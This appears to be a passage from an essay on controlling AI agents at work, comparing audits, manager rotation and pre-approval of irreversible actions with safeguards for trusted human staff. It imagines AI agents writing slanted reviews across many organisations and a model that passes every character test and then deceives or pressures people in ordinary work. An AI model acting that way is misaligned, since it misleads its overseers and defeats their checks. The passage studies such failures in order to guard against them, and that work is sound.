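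The managers could rotate too. A manager who has relied on a helpful assistant every day for three years is badly placed to judge it, and may not want to lose it. New managers would be less attached to the agent, but they would also know less about planning rotas, so they would be more likely to miss a misleading report.

Outside audit may work better on AI than on people. Suppose copies of one agent write reviews for 1,000 organisations, and 2% of the reviews are seriously slanted. An auditor who examines 50 reviews at random has about a 64% chance of finding at least one slanted review. Finding one would cast doubt on the reviews at all 1,000 organisations, since the same model wrote them, whereas catching one dishonest clerk gives little reason to doubt clerks in other offices. Copying also increases the damage, because a fault in the model can affect all 1,000 organisations on the same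 day, while a fault in one clerk would affect only one office.

Speed is a bigger problem for auditors. An annual audit suits human fraud, which often takes months or years to grow, but the attack on myNetwork was over in 34 hours. Actions that people can't undo have to be checked beforehand, and human reviewers can keep up only if there are few of them to check. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance which actions to review, and it should not be the agent. In the hospitals, these might include cancelling a supplier's contract but not swapping two night shifts.

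Many of the safeguards for trusted staff also work through fear. A clerk who expects an audit worries about prison, losing their salary and what colleagues would say, and usually stays honest. An AI system doesn't depend on a salary, and if Herd is right, it may feel no shame either. An audit can still catch its misconduct but may not deter it, so an employer who applies the same rules to an AI agent should expect less protection.

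This response needs more staff time than the others, which may offset much of what the agent saves. It also carries a social risk, because people who get used to treating a system as a colleague may start to trust it like one, or take its side. *Instruction-following AGI* predicts a movement to "free the AGI" and calls it extremely dangerous, particularly if the movement recruits people who control such a system.

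This approach would be failing if separate approvers never disagreed, or if auditors reported a problem and nobody acted, as happened at Barings Bank. The most serious sign of failure would be a model that did well on every character test and then deceived or pressured someone in ordinary work. Its developer could add that situation to the tests, but would have much less reason to believe the next good result.
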